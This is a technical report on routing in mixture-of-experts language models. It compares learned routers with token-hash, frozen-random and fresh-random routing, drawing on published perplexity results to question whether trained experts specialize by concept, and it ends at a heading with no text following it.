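# Hash and random routing in mixture-of-experts models, and what it implies about learned expert specialization

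## How tokens are assigned to experts, and why untrained routers are a useful comparison

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. Language models use these layers to hold more parameters without doing more computation per token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse form now in use, with up to thousands of experts in a layer and up to 137 billion parameters in a model. This form has since become common in very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes one with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token.

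The router picks the experts, and its weights are normally trained along with the rest of the network. Several research groups have instead used an untrained rule, such as a fixed table that maps words to experts, and their models predicted text about as well. This casts doubt on the common view that the router sorts text into meaningful kinds and each expert specializes in one of them.

### The layer and its router

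A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every layer it represents each token by a vector, the hidden state. Attention layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" has a different hidden state in a passage about rivers than in one about loans. Each block of an ordinary Transformer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A model that uses every parameter for every token is called dense. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with N networks of the same shape but with separate weights.

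Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard equations. For a token with hidden state h, the router multiplies h by a weight matrix W to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

z = Wh

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores. If T is that set and Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, the output of the layer is the weighted sum

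y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(h), over the experts i in T.

Suppose four experts get the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. A softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer runs only experts 1 and 2, which reduces computation. Some implementations apply the softmax only to the selected scores, which gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Fedus and colleagues used k = 1.

The router is a tiny part of the model. For *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained a 12-layer model with eight experts per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers. Its routers together hold 73,728 of its roughly 521 million weights.

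The router also gets an indirect training signal. Picking the top k is a discrete step with no gradient. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* that the gradient reaches the router only through the weights pᵢ that multiply the selected experts' outputs, so it does not directly optimize the selection. In the example above, the loss depends on how experts 1 and 2 are weighted, but not on what expert 3 would have done with the token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, studied four openly available MoE models. On the tokens where the model was least certain, they found routes with equal computation and lower loss that the router had not selected. An untrained router that matches a trained one has therefore not matched the best possible routing.

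### Collapse and load balancing

A router trained only on prediction loss tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues called this imbalance self-reinforcing because the favoured experts train faster, so the router selects them even more. These experts need not be better than the others at the start. *Robust Experts* (2025) explains that random initial weights give the experts unequal scores before the first training step, and that an expert receiving no inputs gets no gradient. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) models the process with two experts and one equation, and suggests that softmax routing and positive feedback alone could abruptly shift the load toward one expert.

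The softmax itself can slow an expert's recovery. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show that a small routing probability x changes at the rate x(1−x)²Γ, where Γ measures how strongly the gradients favour that expert. Because the rate includes the factor x, an expert with almost no probability regains it slowly even when it would be useful. The time to recover from a starting probability ε grows like log(1/ε) if Γ stays constant, but like a power of 1/ε, which is far longer, if Γ shrinks along with x.

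Collapse hurts some models more than others. Shazeer and colleagues trained a language model with 256 experts, four of them active per token. Without balancing, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load and test perplexity was 39.8. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better.) With balancing, perplexity fell to 35.6 or 35.7. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, got a similar result with 64 experts in one layer. Perplexity was 24.80 without balancing, hardly better than the dense model's 24.90, and 23.65 with the best balancing setting. But Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, saw experts collapse in the early and late layers of a small model with almost no effect on perplexity, which was 10.674 without balancing and 10.667 with it. That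 model routed whole sequences instead of single tokens, and with only four experts per layer, two of them active, it may have had little spare capacity to lose.

The standard remedy is an extra term in the training loss. Fedus and colleagues write it as

α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over the batch, and α is a small constant (they used 0.01). Many later papers write pᵢ for the average.

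In a layer with four experts and one active per token, perfect balance gives each expert a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability. The sum is then 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, and multiplying by N = 4 gives a term of 1, leaving α aside. Multiplying by N makes the term 1 under perfect balance for any number of experts. If expert 1 instead gets 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, with average probabilities of 0.55 for expert 1 and 0.15 for each of the others, the sum rises to 0.385 + 3 × 0.015 = 0.43 and the term to 1.72. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability, the term reaches 4. The token counts fᵢ have no gradient, so training can reduce the term only by changing the probabilities Pᵢ, and the gradient for each Pᵢ is proportional to Nfᵢ. In the 70% example, Nfᵢ is 2.8 for expert 1 and 0.4 for each of the others, so training shifts probability away from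 expert 1.

The formula does not take into account what the tokens are. A router that sent four equally common kinds of word to four different experts would score 1, and so would a router that assigned tokens to the experts in turn, regardless of content. The formula also does not measure how strongly the router favors one expert for each token. Xu and colleagues note that individual inputs can concentrate heavily on single experts while the totals stay even.

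Balancing also spreads work across the hardware, since the experts usually sit on different devices. In the system of Fedus and colleagues, each expert has a fixed capacity per batch, and tokens beyond it skip the layer. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) compares the balance loss with three alternatives. BASE solves an assignment problem so that every expert gets exactly the same number of tokens, Sinkhorn routing reaches approximate balance by repeated normalization, and a third method adjusts a bias on each expert's score according to that expert's recent load. DeepSeek-V4 avoids the usual batch-wide balance loss and adds only a slight one within each sequence.

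*Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021), an early paper, claimed that the learned routers it examined were routing at random. It reports that the balance loss cut load imbalance from around 10% to under 0.4%, while the router's average confidence settled at only 0.55 to 0.60. This is weak evidence, because random routing would produce even loads and low confidence, but so would a router that consistently sent each token to the same expert by a small margin. A better test is to build an untrained router and see how well the model performs with it.

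### Three routers that nobody trains

Researchers have used three main kinds of untrained router. They differ in whether the choice of expert depends on the input and whether training can still influence that choice.

| Router | Does the choice depend on the input? | Can training still influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token hash | Yes, on the token's identity alone | No |
| Frozen random | Yes, on the hidden state, and so on context | Yes, by changing the hidden states |
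| Fresh random | No | No |

Token hash routing assigns every vocabulary item to an expert in advance, so "bank" goes to the same expert in every sentence. Roller and colleagues fill a lookup table before training, while Clark and colleagues divide the token's ID by the number of experts and use the remainder to choose the expert. The expert receives the full hidden state, so its output can still depend on context. DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing in its first several blocks.

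A frozen random router uses the same equations as a learned one, but W keeps its random initial values. It divides the space of hidden states into regions with fixed boundaries. The assignments are still partly learned, because the rest of the network keeps training and can move a token's hidden state across a boundary. Fan and colleagues observe that the model can therefore learn a specialization by adapting its representations to the router.

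Fresh random routing makes a new random assignment of tokens to experts at every step. Mohamud and colleagues sample random scores in each forward pass. Fan and colleagues instead redraw the router's weights at each training iteration, so identical hidden states still go to the same expert within an iteration. In both versions, no expert reliably receives the same kind of token from one step to the next.

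The router names in the literature are misleading. Roller and colleagues use "random hash" for a token hash, which assigns each token to an expert using a random but fixed table. The "hash" router in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) uses a token's position in the text and ignores which token it is.

Untrained routers can load experts unevenly, though people often call them perfectly balanced by construction. Only a router that makes a fresh, uniformly random choice for each token is balanced, and only on average. If 1,024 tokens each pick one of eight experts at random, an expert receives 128 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. A token hash sends every occurrence of a token to the same expert, so common tokens create uneven loads. If one token makes up 4% of a text and there are 64 experts, its expert receives more than twice an equal share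 of 1.6%. Roller and colleagues therefore also built a balanced table, assigning the most frequent tokens first, each to the expert with the lowest load so far, but this could not equalize the loads completely. Frozen routers can be as unbalanced as learned ones. In models trained without a balance loss, Mohamud and colleagues found that the busiest of eight experts took 44.9% of the tokens under a frozen router and 45.3% under a learned one, averaged over layers, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

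### What it means for an expert to specialize

Expert specialization is the degree to which an expert receives and is adapted to a distinct kind of input. Discussions of it conflate three claims that need different evidence.

In one sense, experts are specialized if they differ from one another. This is nearly always true and not very informative, because experts start from different random weights and would differ even if each token were sent to an expert chosen at random every time it appeared.

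Specialization can also mean that the experts receive distinct inputs. A token hash meets this definition completely, because it assigns each vocabulary item to only one expert. But it doesn't group related tokens, so a random table may well assign "Tuesday", a comma and "liver" to the same expert.

The important claim for interpretation is that experts match concepts. In this report, an expert is concept-aligned if its inputs share a property that people can name and that goes beyond a list of tokens. "Words about money" would qualify if the expert received "bank" in a passage about loans but not in one about rivers. If the expert received "bank", "loan" and "credit" wherever they occurred, the routing could be no more than a lookup table.

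Falke and colleagues say that no metric of expert specialization has won wide acceptance, and they propose routing purity for text whose groups are known beforehand. They train on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, then calculate the share of each expert's tokens that come from its most common language and average it over the experts. A random token hash should score not far above one eighth, even though its experts receive entirely separate tokens. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses small artificial networks and counts the input features that each expert represents monosemantically, meaning without mixing them with others. It treats experts with more such features as more specialized.

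Researchers also disagree about what real experts specialize in. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some find broad subjects such as coding or biology, while others find mostly surface syntax. The paper argues instead that experts carry out narrow tasks that often belong to one domain.

In this dispute, untrained routers serve as a control for judging what a trained router has learned. Roller and colleagues thought their hash results might mean that no existing method was routing particularly well. Ternovtsii and Bilak also found similar perplexities across various routers, but maintain that experts can still specialize. Comparing fresh random routing with a token hash shows what a model gains when each expert keeps seeing the same tokens. Comparing a frozen router with a learned one shows what training W adds, once the rest of the network has had the chance to adapt to either.

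## Sending each vocabulary item to a fixed expert

In early 2021, Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues looked in *BASE Layers* at which words their learned router sent to each expert. One expert most often received numbers, and another most often received possessives such as "his" and "its". Assignments to many other experts seemed to depend on longer context, but the token itself often predicted the expert well. They concluded that the router relied mainly on fairly superficial signals and that even simpler techniques might be worth trying.

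A few months later, Roller and colleagues at the same company removed the router and gave every vocabulary item a permanent expert. In several comparisons, their models predicted text better than models with the leading learned routers of the time.

### The lookup table

In the main experiments the table has 8,008 entries, one per vocabulary item, and 64 experts, so each expert gets about 125 different tokens. When token x arrives with hidden state h, the layer looks up the expert number hash(x) and runs that expert alone:

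y = E_hash(x)(h)

A learned top-1 router would multiply this output by the probability pᵢ. The hash layer has no probabilities, so it leaves the chosen expert's output unscaled. It also has no router weights, which saves only 65,600 parameters out of 751 million.

The token alone picks the expert, but much of the benefit depends on the context in the hidden state that the expert receives. *StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used a fixed token-to-expert table for the last 90% of training and tried the expert layer at several depths of a 12-block model. Perplexity was 19.28 with the layer in the middle of the network. With the layer before the first block, where attention has not yet added any context, it was 22.82, hardly better than the dense model's 23.02. Roller and colleagues also got their best results from later layers. Their hash layer still worked fairly well in the first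 decoder layer, but even there the experts come after an attention step.

### Why no table can equalize the loads

Roller and colleagues build their balanced table by going through the tokens from most to least frequent and assigning each one to the expert with the smallest load so far. For example, suppose there are four experts and eight tokens that make up 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5% of a text. The first four tokens go to four different experts, the fifth joins the expert with 10%, and the last three go to experts that still have less than 25%. The final loads are 30, 25, 25 and 20%. The largest load exceeds the equal share of 25%, but no other table could lower it, because a table sends every occurrence of a token to the same expert.

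Fixed assignment also loads experts unevenly on real text. With 64 experts, an equal share is 1/64, or about 1.56%, and any token more common than that gives its expert more than an equal share even if the expert receives nothing else. Word frequencies fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so a few words are far more common than that. In one widely used sample of a million words of American English, "the" makes up about 6.9% of the text, "of" 3.6% and "and" 2.8%. If each of these words has its own expert, the expert for "the" receives more than four times an equal share. The other 61 experts divide the remaining 86.7%, or 1.42% each if split evenly.

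Adding experts makes the load more uneven. With eight experts, an equal share is 12.5% of tokens, and "the" accounts for less than that. With 512, an equal share is just under 0.2%, and "the" alone is about 35 times that. Clark and colleagues simulated the loads using token frequencies from their validation text and found that they became less even as the number of experts rose. The balanced table helped at 64 experts but made little difference at 8 or 512. Their remainder rule spread tokens slightly more evenly than a random table. Their tokenizer numbers tokens roughly by frequency, so the most common ones have neighbouring IDs and go to different experts. In their training system, an expert could take up to twice the average load, and tokens beyond that skipped the layer.

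Uneven loads slow training across many devices, but they hardly affected prediction in Roller and colleagues' experiments, where perplexity was 23.16 with the balanced table and 23.22 with the random one. Under a fixed table, the imbalance cannot reinforce itself as it does with a learned router, because a lightly loaded expert keeps its tokens throughout training.

### Results against Switch and BASE

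Most of the experiments used 1.5 billion training examples from Reddit, in which the model read a thread and generated the next comment. The dense baseline had 222 million parameters, with two encoder layers and eleven decoder layers. Roller and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network in the seventh decoder layer with experts of the same size, so computation per token stayed about the same while the parameter count rose to 751 million for 64 experts. They compared the hash layer with Switch, the learned top-1 router with a balance loss. They tuned the weight of that loss on the validation set, a setting the hash layer didn't have.

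| Data | Expert layers | Dense | Switch | Token hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | One, with 16 experts | 24.90 | 24.00 | 24.01 |
| Reddit | One, with 32 experts | 24.90 | 23.79 | 23.58 |
| Reddit | One, with 64 experts | 24.90 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit | One, with 128 experts | 24.90 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit | Five, with 16 experts each | 24.90 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Large English corpus (about 100 billion tokens) | One, with 64 experts | 28.85 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
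| Wikitext-103, 8,008-token dictionary | One, with 16 experts | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikitext-103, 267,739-word dictionary | One, with 16 experts | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

These are validation perplexities. They are comparable only within a row, except that the Reddit rows can also be compared with each other because they use the same data and dictionary. The paper gives one number per configuration, without a spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

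On Reddit, the two routers tied with 16 experts, and the hash router did better as the number of experts grew. Roller and colleagues guessed that learning to route matters more with few experts, whereas many different assignments work well with many experts. The 64-expert hash model also beat a wider dense model of about the same total size, which scored 23.32. A deeper dense model of that size beat both, at 22.72, but both dense models use more computation per token than the hash model.

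With five expert layers, the order reversed. Switch scored 23.00 at its best balance-loss setting, and the hash model scored 23.21. With a weaker balance loss, Switch scored 23.19, about the same as the hash model.

Hashing's clearest loss was on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the standard dictionary of 267,739 whole words. There it achieved only a little over half of Switch's improvement over the dense model. With a dictionary of 8,008 word pieces, the hash was slightly better than Switch. The text was the same, so the difference must come from how the tokenizer divided it. Roller and colleagues concluded that a hash over a smaller dictionary is easier to learn from. This may be because most entries in the large dictionary are rare words. An expert gets few chances to learn about any one of them, and the other words randomly assigned to it don't help. A learned router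 can use a rare word's hidden state to send it to the same expert as words from similar contexts.

After fine-tuning on a set of dialogue tasks, the models ranked in the same order as on Reddit. The dense model scored 14.21, Switch 13.67 and the hash model 13.45 (lower is better). Freezing Switch's router during fine-tuning gave 13.61, so training the router further brought no benefit there.

The largest test compared hashing with BASE in models with 4.5 billion parameters. During training, BASE uses an auction algorithm to give each expert the same number of tokens while maximizing the total score. At test time, Lewis and colleagues drop the equal-numbers rule and send each token to its best-scoring expert. A balanced assignment covers all the tokens of a text at once, so the routing of earlier tokens would depend on later ones and reveal information about them.

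Roller and colleagues reused the code, data and training settings of BASE and changed only the routing. Their model had a single layer of 32 experts in the middle of the network. The hash model had lower perplexity than BASE at every point up to 40,000 steps. It also completed about 11% more updates per second, because BASE shuffles tokens between devices before assigning them and a fixed table doesn't need this step. Splitting the same number of parameters over three hash layers gave a small further improvement.

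In later comparisons the routers were again close, but hashing was not consistently better. In the smaller models that Dai and colleagues trained, with 32 experts, validation perplexity was 19.63 for the hash, 19.79 for Switch and 20.04 for BASE, but on the test set Switch was marginally ahead of the hash, at 19.20 against 19.25. In their larger models, with 64 experts, the hash and BASE were nearly equal, at 16.37 and 16.36.

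The number of expert layers seems to matter more. Nearly all the wins for hashing in 2021 came from models with one expert layer. Clark and colleagues varied this number for hashing and for a learned router, a version of BASE that uses Sinkhorn normalization to balance loads approximately. The two performed similarly with one expert layer, but with more expert layers the learned router kept improving while hashing levelled off. In their main scaling experiments, which had experts in every other layer, hashing came last of three methods. When they made the learned router choose experts only at the first expert layer and reuse that choice in all later ones, its loss was similar to hashing's. The learned router's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing again at each layer.

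### What the choice of expert has to depend on

To find out why a fixed table works, Roller and colleagues changed the information used to choose each token's expert, but kept the Reddit model with one layer of 64 experts.

| Rule that picks the expert | Purpose of the comparison | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Current token, balanced table | Main method | 23.16 |
| Current token, random table | Effect of balance | 23.22 |
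| Current token, similar tokens dispersed | Effect of separating similar tokens | 23.17 |
| Current token, similar tokens clustered | Effect of grouping similar tokens | 23.90 |
| Previous token | Value of the nearest context | 24.16 |
| Previous and current token (bigram) | Value of adding context | 24.19 |
| No routing (dense model) | Baseline | 24.90 |
| A dense model's guess at the next token | Value of a predicted answer | 25.02 |
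| Position in the text | Sanity check | 25.07 |
| The actual next token (oracle) | Upper limit | 1.97 |

The model that routes by position did slightly worse than the dense model, even though it has more than three times as many parameters. Each of its experts handles the tokens at certain positions in a comment, so it never receives a consistent kind of word. Extra capacity alone therefore does not explain why the token hash works. The experts have to divide the text by something that matters for prediction.

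Routing by the previous token achieved less than half of the improvement, as might be expected, since the last word of a text usually constrains the next word more than the one before it does. The bigram rule, which uses both tokens, did no better, for less obvious reasons. Roller and colleagues suggested that the previous token adds a less relevant feature and that there are too many pairs. A dictionary of 8,008 tokens has about 64 million possible pairs. A bigram table scatters the occurrences of "bank" over the 64 experts according to the preceding word. This can separate "river bank" from "savings bank", but it also means that each expert learns about "bank" from only a fraction of the examples. On Wikitext, hashing did worse with the larger dictionary, which fits this explanation.

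The oracle reaches a perplexity of 1.97 only because the answer leaks into the routing. The table picks the expert using the next token, which is the token the model has to predict. Suppose expert 17 is assigned "loan", "river" and about 120 other tokens. During training, it runs only when the correct answer is one of these, so it learns to give almost no probability to any other token. At test time, the choice of expert rules out about 63 in every 64 vocabulary items, and the model only has to choose among the rest.

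A perplexity of 24.90 corresponds to log₂ 24.90, or about 4.6 bits of uncertainty per token, and a perplexity of 1.97 corresponds to about 1 bit. The choice of expert therefore leaked about 3.6 bits per token, well within the 6 bits that a choice among 64 experts can carry. No real router could do this, because the next token is not available when the model makes its prediction. The oracle shows how much information the choice of expert can convey, but not how much better a real router could become.

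Roller and colleagues also tried routing by a predicted next token instead of the true one. A separately trained dense Transformer made the prediction, and the table used it to choose the expert. Perplexity was 25.02, no better than the dense baseline, which they attributed to the bias of the predictions. A routing rule can therefore depend on the content of the text and still give no improvement over a dense model.

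This made them suspect that the hidden state was a poor basis for routing. Learned routers use hidden states, which become more like predictions of the next token through the layers of a Transformer. To test this, they trained a version of Switch, called Token Switch, whose router computed expert scores only from a separate learned vector for the current token. Removing the router's access to context improved perplexity from 23.65 to 23.43 with 64 experts and from 23.52 to 23.26 with 128.

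Token Switch still fell short of the untrained hash table, which scored 23.16 and 22.89. Removing context from the router closed a little under half of the gap between Switch and the hash table, so the rest must have another cause. Token Switch still changes its assignments during training, needs a balance loss, and scales the expert's output by a probability. It can also send similar tokens to the same expert.

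### Whether similar tokens should share an expert

People usually picture a mixture of experts as sending related words to the same expert. To test this, Roller and colleagues grouped the token vectors of a trained dense model with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and assigned each cluster to one expert. Words that the dense model represents similarly, perhaps "Monday" and "Tuesday", then share an expert. For the dispersed table, they used the same clusters but spread each cluster's members evenly over all the experts, so "Monday" and "Tuesday" would usually go to different experts.

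Clustering raised perplexity to 23.90, and dispersing the same clusters across experts brought it back to 23.17. The paper explains this by suggesting that experts are most useful for fine distinctions. A shared network can already distinguish "Monday" from "liver", but it has more trouble with two words that have nearly the same hidden state and different likely continuations. Separate weights help with those pairs. The paper adds that Switch and BASE compute their scores from simple functions of the hidden state, which tend to group similar tokens, and that this could be a disadvantage of learned routing.

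The evidence for this explanation is only partial. The difference between the dispersed table and a random one is negligible (23.17 against 23.22), though the dispersed table should clearly win if separating similar words were valuable in itself. A random table with 64 experts already separates most similar words, which may leave little to gain. The clusters may also have been very unequal in size, since k-means ignores word frequency. Common function words resemble one another and could easily overload one expert. Uneven load is unlikely to account for the whole penalty, because random tables are uneven too and lose little by it, but the experiment does not separate the effect of similarity from that of load.

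*StableMoE* provides stronger evidence against the view that grouping is harmful. For the first 6,000 of 60,000 steps, Dai and colleagues trained a router with a balance loss, and trained a second, smaller router to predict its choices from the token's identity alone. They then froze the smaller router and used it for the rest of training. The frozen router was a fixed lookup table, like the hash, but its entries were learned. It grouped related words, so that one expert received mostly adjectives, another conjunctions, another pronouns and another numerals. It still beat the random hash, with a perplexity of 19.28 against 19.63 in the smaller models and 16.22 against 16.37 in the larger ones.

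Part of this advantage may come not from the table but from a learned weight, which depends on the hidden state and by which *StableMoE* multiplies the expert's output. The hash layer has no such weight. But the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that similar tokens should go to different experts. Clusters taken from a finished dense model may be the wrong ones, while training can find groups of words that benefit from sharing weights. These groups are still only lists of words, so the experts are not concept-aligned.

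Experiments with several hash tables fit the idea of fine distinctions better. In multi-hashing, Roller and colleagues split each expert's weight matrices into N segments and used N different tables, each of which selected one segment. The layer joined the selected segments into a complete feed-forward network, so "Monday" and "Tuesday" might share the first segment and differ in the second. The total number of parameters stayed the same.

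With 32 experts and one table, about 250 tokens share exactly the same weights. With two tables, there are 32² = 1,024 combinations, so about eight tokens share each one. With four, there are over a million, so almost every token has its own combination but still shares each segment with many others. Perplexity fell from 23.58 with one table to 23.48 with two, 23.38 with four and 23.28 with eight. The eight-table result is close to the 23.16 of a single table with 64 experts, which needs over 50% more parameters. With 16 experts, perplexity fell from 24.01 to 23.73 with four tables but rose to 23.83 with eight.

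Using different tables in different layers has a similar effect. The model with five expert layers scored 23.74 with one table reused throughout and 23.21 with a separate table for each layer. With separate tables, two words that share an expert in one layer can go to different experts in the next. But Clark and colleagues made much the same change in their own models, by permuting the tokens differently before each layer's hash, and saw no difference. They concluded that giving a fixed rule more possible routes does not necessarily improve it. Nobody has explained why the two experiments disagree.

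### Stable assignments

Roller and colleagues also pointed out that every learned router trains together with its experts, so the set of tokens an expert must handle keeps changing while the expert is learning to handle it. A hash layer avoids this problem because its assignments are fixed from the first step. They suspected this was why, in the comparison with BASE, the hash model's experts could specialize early and BASE later became mildly unstable.

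Dai and colleagues checked a BASE model every 500 steps and recorded, for each token in the validation text, the last time its expert differed from its final one. 40.9% of the tokens had not yet settled on their final expert after 20% of training, 29.1% after half, and 15.4% after 80%. Each change wastes some training, because training on the token has been improving the weights of an expert that will not process it in the finished model.

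*StableMoE* then applied its two-stage procedure to BASE. Freezing an imitation of BASE's router after 6,000 steps, a tenth of the run, lowered perplexity from 20.04 to 19.41. The random hash reached 19.63, so the BASE router had already found a better table than a random one by that point. In *StableMoE*'s own model, freezing the router lowered perplexity from 19.48 to 19.28.

The frozen router in these comparisons also ignores context, which the Token Switch experiment suggests can help by itself. Another set of runs partly separates the effect of freezing from that of ignoring context. Dai and colleagues replaced the small token-based router with routers that use context, and froze them after 15,000 steps. A convolutional network and Transformers with one and two layers gave perplexities between 19.38 and 19.42, slightly better than 19.48 without freezing. A three-layer Transformer did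 worse, at 19.65. The token-based router, frozen at the same point, was the best at 19.34. Stability probably helps, but the gain from stability alone looks small. Dai and colleagues thought the more complex routers might have had too weak a training signal, since they learned only by imitating another router's choice among 32 experts.

Roller and colleagues suspected that no existing router worked particularly well, but they thought learned routers were still worth researching, with the hash as a baseline to beat. A year later, *StableMoE* supported this view by showing that a table filled in by training did better than a random one. There was therefore something for a router to learn, and Switch and BASE had been losing at least some of it by changing their assignments throughout training.

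Fixed tables also remained in use as a method in their own right. Dos Santos, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Augmented Language Models through Mixture of Word Experts*, assigned a large set of experts to specific words and treated the experts as a memory for facts. Their model outperformed ordinary MoE models on tasks that depend on knowledge. In *DeepSeek-V4*, hash layers replaced dense layers used in the previous version.

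## Two kinds of random router: frozen weights and fresh random choices

A frozen random router applies the same rule to the hidden state throughout training, while fresh random routing keeps changing which experts it picks. In ordinary language models, frozen routers perform nearly as well as learned ones, but fresh random choices can make a model perform worse than a dense one.

### Scores of the two random routers

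Fan and colleagues tested both routers in models based on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model with 124 million parameters. They replaced each feed-forward network with four experts of the same size and ran two of them per token. They trained each model on about 6 billion tokens, either from Wikipedia in four languages or from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. Mohamud and colleagues used a base model of the same size with eight experts per layer, two of them active. They trained it on OpenWebText and measured perplexity on WikiText.

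| Source | Test data | Dense | Learned router | Frozen random | Fresh random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Wikipedia, four languages | 10.831 | 9.907 | 9.810 | 11.752 |
| Fan and colleagues | OpenWebText | 24.387 | 22.632 | 22.687 | 26.879 |
| Mohamud and colleagues | WikiText | 33.6 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 34.6 |

Fresh random routing did worse than the dense model in all three rows, even in the third, where the dense model does less computation per token than the MoE models. Its feed-forward network in that row is only as large as one expert, and the MoE models run two. In the first two rows, the dense model has a double-width feed-forward network, so it does about as much computation per token as the MoE models.

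The small differences between learned and frozen routers could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues trained each model only once, and the frozen router did better than the learned one on one dataset and worse on the other. Mohamud and colleagues repeated some of their GPT-2 runs with three random seeds and fewer training tokens. In those runs, the learned router's WikiText perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.69, more than twice the 0.3 gap between the learned and frozen routers in the table. The 7.6 gap between frozen and fresh random routing is far too large to be due to chance.

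Results were similar on other tests. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, perplexity was 19.3 with the learned router, 20.1 with the frozen one and 35.0 with fresh random choices, compared with 31.6 for the dense model. The frozen router did slightly better than the learned one on three multiple-choice tests.

Fan and colleagues also routed whole sequences instead of single tokens, and the frozen router beat the learned one on both datasets (10.601 vs. 10.666 and 24.590 vs. 24.980, where lower is better). They then gave the OpenWebText models exam questions from six subject areas and recorded which experts processed them. The learned and frozen routers assigned the questions to experts in similar ways, with weak preferences by topic. What looks like topic specialization can therefore appear even when the router's weights never change.

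From these results, Fan and colleagues suggest that learned routing "may not be essential". The experiments support this for the router's weights, but they do not show that the assignment of tokens to experts can go unlearned, because training can still change the assignment by changing the frozen router's inputs.

### Why freezing the router does not freeze the routing

Each attention and feed-forward layer in a Transformer adds its output to the hidden state, so the vector that reaches a router is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to break a routing decision down into the contributions of earlier components.

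Let P be a frozen router matrix with N rows, one per expert, and d columns, one per coordinate of the hidden state h. The scores are Ph. Suppose that some other scores z* would give a lower loss. Earlier layers can produce exactly these scores by adding the vector

δ = Pᵀ(PPᵀ)⁻¹(z* − Ph)

to the hidden state, because

P(h + δ) = Ph + PPᵀ(PPᵀ)⁻¹(z* − Ph) = z*.

The formula requires PPᵀ to have an inverse. It does when P has full row rank, meaning that no expert's row is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix of independent random numbers from a continuous distribution has full row rank with probability one, provided there are no more experts than coordinates.

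For example, a router for two experts and three-coordinate hidden states could have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The hidden state (1, 0, 0) gets the scores 1 and 0, so the router picks expert 1. To reverse the scores, the formula gives δ = (−1, 1, 0). The new hidden state, (0, 1, 0), gets the scores 0 and 1, so the same router picks expert 2. The model can also add any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the hidden state without affecting the scores, since this vector is perpendicular to both rows.

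In general, the scores depend on only N of the d dimensions, and the model can use the others without affecting the routing. In Mohamud and colleagues' GPT-2 models, each router uses 8 of 768 dimensions. For a typical random P, changing every score by about its usual size takes a vector only roughly √(N/d) times as long as the hidden state, or about a tenth as long in these models.

A frozen router can produce the same scores as a trained router with matrix W. Setting z* = Wh in the formula gives the required change to the hidden state.

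Training can find such changes because the gradient passes through the weights pᵢ, which depend on the scores. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, the hidden state receives the gradient Pᵀg through the router. This vector lies in the same N dimensions as δ, so ordinary training pushes the hidden state in directions that change the routing. A learned router passes back a gradient of the same form and also updates its own matrix, and freezing the router removes only that update.

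Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described this effect in *Sparse MoE as the New Dropout*. They split the feed-forward networks of several models into small experts, used a frozen random router, and called its assignments "implicitly optimized" because the vectors for the same input keep changing during training. Their models reached lower loss than models with learned routers, but this does not isolate the effect of freezing the router, because they also steadily raised the number of active experts during training.

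The derivation shows which scores are reachable, but earlier layers still have to compute the right change for each token, and they can't always compute it exactly. For example, the last attention layer before the router contributes to h, and no layer before it has access to its output.

In most Transformers, normalization also prevents very large scores by rescaling the hidden state to a standard length before it reaches the router. This divides every score by the same number, so their order stays the same. Only the order determines which experts run, so normalization limits how unequal the weights pᵢ can be but hardly limits the choice of experts. GPT-2's normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor and adds a trained constant, so training these parameters can also shift a frozen router's scores.

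Attention layers, experts and the final prediction also use these dimensions of the hidden state, and a vector that an early layer adds for routing stays there unless a later layer cancels it. With a separate random matrix in each of 12 layers, eight experts per layer take up 96 dimensions, an eighth of the total. These conflicts should be mild in a wide model, where random directions are nearly perpendicular, but they become serious when the number of experts approaches the number of dimensions.

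### Reading the scores directly from the hidden state

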